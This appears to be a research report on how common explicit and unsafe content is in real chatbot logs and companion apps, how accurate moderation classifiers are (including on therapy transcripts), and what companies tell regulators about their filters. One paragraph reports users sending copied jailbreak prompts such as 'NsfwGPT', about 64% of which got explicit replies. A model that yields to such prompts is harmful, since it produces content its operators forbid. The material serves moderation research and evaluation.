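All three researchers also labelled a random sample of 300 conversations, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.80 for explicit content. Against the labels they agreed on, o4-mini had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.69. It therefore missed more explicit conversations than it wrongly flagged, and correcting for both errors raises the share of explicit conversations from 10% to about 12%. This correction is rough because the published scores suggest that the sample contained only about 40 explicit conversations, so the true recall could be between about 0.55 and 0.80. The model would have entirely missed explicit content that began after the third exchange or appeared in a conversation that mentioned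 an email.

o4-mini was prompted to count a conversation as explicit even when the chatbot declined, so the 10% is the share of conversations in which users requested explicit content. The share with explicit replies would be lower. For example, if the chatbot declined a quarter of the requests, 7.5% of conversations would contain explicit replies.

WildChat gives some idea of the true figure. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet, and counted an attempt as successful if either detector flagged the reply. Four of the prompts have names that suggest erotica, such as "NsfwGPT". Users sent these prompts 6,744 times, and about 64% of the attempts succeeded. If explicit requests in general succeeded as often, the rate would fall from 10% to about 6.5%. However, people who use jailbreaks may ask for more extreme material than others, and the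 detectors may have missed some successes.

The flagged shares of user turns and chatbot turns can also change differently over time. In April and May 2023, the detectors flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns in WildChat. After OpenAI updated its models on June 27, the rate for chatbot turns fell sharply and stayed below the rate for user turns. Counting only replies would have shown a large drop in toxic content, but much of that drop came from the model refusing more often rather than from users requesting such content less.

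A few very active users strongly affect all of these rates. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, the share that involved fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. They don't give the same calculation for explicit content, but its share would probably fall too.

Repeated stories can also lead a detector to make the same mistake many times. One user started thousands of conversations with nearly the same story, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour at school. Conversations about this game make up 3.9% of the English conversations. A model that misjudged one recurring storyline could shift the overall explicit rate by whole percentage points, and a random sample of 300 conversations would include only roughly a dozen about the game. Repetition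 could also inflate a classifier's test score if versions of one story appeared in both the training and test sets.

### How common unsafe content is

The next table lists the rates observed in real chatbot traffic. One row comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which examined chat sessions that companion chatbot users donated for research.

| Conversations | What the rate counts | Share |
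|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | User turns that OpenAI's tool flagged | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User turns that OpenAI's tool flagged | 3.1% |
| WildChat | User turns that OpenAI's tool flagged | 6.1% |
| ToxicChat | First messages labelled toxic, mostly by people | 7.1% |
| WildChat, English only | Conversations that o4-mini labelled explicit | 10% |
| Donated companion chats | Sessions with romantic or intimate roleplay | 68% |

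Yan and colleagues conclude that their collection is less toxic than earlier ones. The difference from WildChat is large, but the difference from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public website for trying out chatbots, is too small to support that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues estimated the 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M from a random sample of 1,000 examples with about two user turns each, so the figure is uncertain by at least 0.8 percentage points either way.

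Differences in how the researchers collected the conversations probably explain most of the gap between ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat's conversations come from links that users published, and few people publish their sexual roleplay. WildChat's chatbot was free and required no account, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this attracted users who wanted to test its limits with explicit or forbidden requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5.4% of all WildChat user turns as sexual, which was 88.5% of the user turns it flagged. OpenAI also changed the tool during these years, so the two studies may not have used the same version.

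Rates per turn and per conversation aren't comparable either, because a conversation counts as flagged if any one of its turns is flagged. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat, but 6.8% of conversations had at least one flagged user turn.

A flag rate can also differ from the base rate. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's tool caught 39% of toxic messages at a false positive rate of 1%. If these error rates applied to ShareChat, a flag rate of 2.9% would mean that 5% of user turns were toxic. If the tool instead caught 90% of toxic turns and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the true share would be 1%. It is impossible to tell from the logs alone which estimate is closer.

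Even so, general chatbots and companions differ by far more than these uncertainties. In the donated sessions, 68.0% included romantic and intimate roleplay, and 30.7% included "risky and dark" roleplay with illicit or taboo scenarios. People who donate their chats may not be typical, and romantic roleplay need not be explicit. But a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would have a precision of 22% if 3% of texts broke the rules, and 95% if 68% did. A companion service that forbids romance would therefore get high precision. One that permits romance but forbids explicit scenes has to tell the two apart within its ordinary traffic, where the borderline cases are.

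### Therapy transcripts with human labels

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people label real conversations. They used 258 counselling transcripts, 154 high quality and 104 low quality. The counsellors were human, so the study shows how detectors handle counselling conversations, but not how often chatbots give harmful counselling. Two of the researchers both labelled the first 25 low-quality transcripts, with agreement of 0.64 (kappa), then divided the rest between them.

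They ran OpenAI's moderation tool, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 five times each on every conversation and took the majority verdict. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a generative model, on CounselBench, a collection of answers to mental health questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and random guessing scores 0.5. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

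| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 8.6% | 3.4% | 0.526 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 0% | 0.514 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 32.5% | 0.509 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 51.4% | 35.0% | 0.582 |

None of the four detectors did much better than guessing. The differences between them are also uncertain. Three of the recalls correspond exactly to 1, 12 and 18 out of 35, which suggests that the test had only 35 harmful texts. If so, Mistral's true recall could be 17 points higher or lower than measured.

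Llama Guard's false alarms come mainly from its policy. It flagged 28% of the transcripts, and about 90% of those flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category that forbids financial, medical and legal advice. That rule doesn't suit counselling, where giving guidance is part of the job. (The 28% must refer to a slightly different set of texts from the table, where Llama Guard flagged about a third of both harmful and harmless ones.) An operator could delete the category from the prompt, but if 90% of the correct flags also fell under it, recall would drop to about 3%, and Llama Guard would miss nearly all harmful texts, as ShieldGemma does.

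The reason OpenAI's tool missed so much is harder to determine because Kim and colleagues describe their labels in two ways. When describing their method, they say annotators applied OpenAI's own categories, such as harassment, self-harm and sexual content. If so, the tool missed 91% of what its own policy covers, which is a failure of the model. When describing their results, they say the labels mark therapist responses that were toxic or inappropriate for counselling. If so, much of the failure would come from the policy, because a dismissive reply to a distressed client is bad counselling but breaks none of OpenAI's rules.

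Mistral was fine-tuned on counselling examples, so its criteria for harm should have fitted the task better. It still missed half of the harmful texts and flagged 35% of the acceptable ones. These errors come mostly from the model and its training data, which consisted of single answers rather than whole sessions. It caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful texts than Llama Guard, with almost the same false alarm rate.

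Kim and colleagues also tried giving detectors one another's category definitions, to separate the effect of the policy from that of the model, but got no reliable results. OpenAI's tool, for example, works only with its own fixed categories.

### What companies report using

The most detailed accounts from companion services come from Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, can require companies to answer questions. It sent notices to four companies in October 2025 and summarised their answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026). The answers cover July to September 2025, and eSafety did not test them. The table shows the companies' reported checks for pornography, which here includes sexually explicit chats with children.

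| Service | Users' prompts | Replies and other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Classifiers on all models, with keyword blocklists outside the under-18 version | Classifiers on all text, image and video models |
| Chai | Tools on a third of its models, none on 22% | A reward model, except on one model that a partner hosts |
| Nomi | Classifiers and keyword blocklists on half of its models | Tools on some models, but not on its main one |
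| Chub AI | None | None |

Chai could use a reward model, which scores possible replies, to steer its chatbots away from explicit replies. When Chai flagged a prompt as inappropriate, it used a different model, trained for the purpose, to notify the user. Chub AI relied on choosing chat models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. eSafety's text and chart are inconsistent about whether the outputs of a third or two thirds of Nomi's models went unchecked.

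Of the four, only Character.AI reported checks on both sides of the conversation for every model where eSafety expected them. For users under 18, it adjusted its classifiers to filter out a larger share of content on harmful topics, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. It has since closed the under-18 version of its chat in Australia, and Chub AI has withdrawn from the country.

None of the four gave the regulator a numerical error rate. Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall but its methods didn't translate into a single error rate. Users' reports supply a few human labels. In three months, Character.AI received 3,164 reports about pornography that it confirmed as breaches of its terms, and Chai received 504. Some of these were presumably texts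 or images that the filters had missed, but nobody can calculate recall from them, because most users don't report what they see.

The companies behind general chatbots describe using both small and large models. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reviews content on biology and self-harm that small classifiers select. It also checks generated images and Sora 2 videos step by step as the system produces them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that classifiers examine text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers. Neither description gives the order of checks for sexual text.

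Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes real-time detectors that are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned for the purpose. Anthropic calls these "classifiers" too, so when a company such as Character.AI reports using classifiers, readers can't tell from the word alone whether they are encoders or large language models.

Perspective, the widely used toxicity-scoring service that Lin and colleagues used to filter ToxicChat, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and won't help customers move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to repeat earlier measurements with Perspective, whereas anyone can download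 Detoxify and run it again on the same logs.
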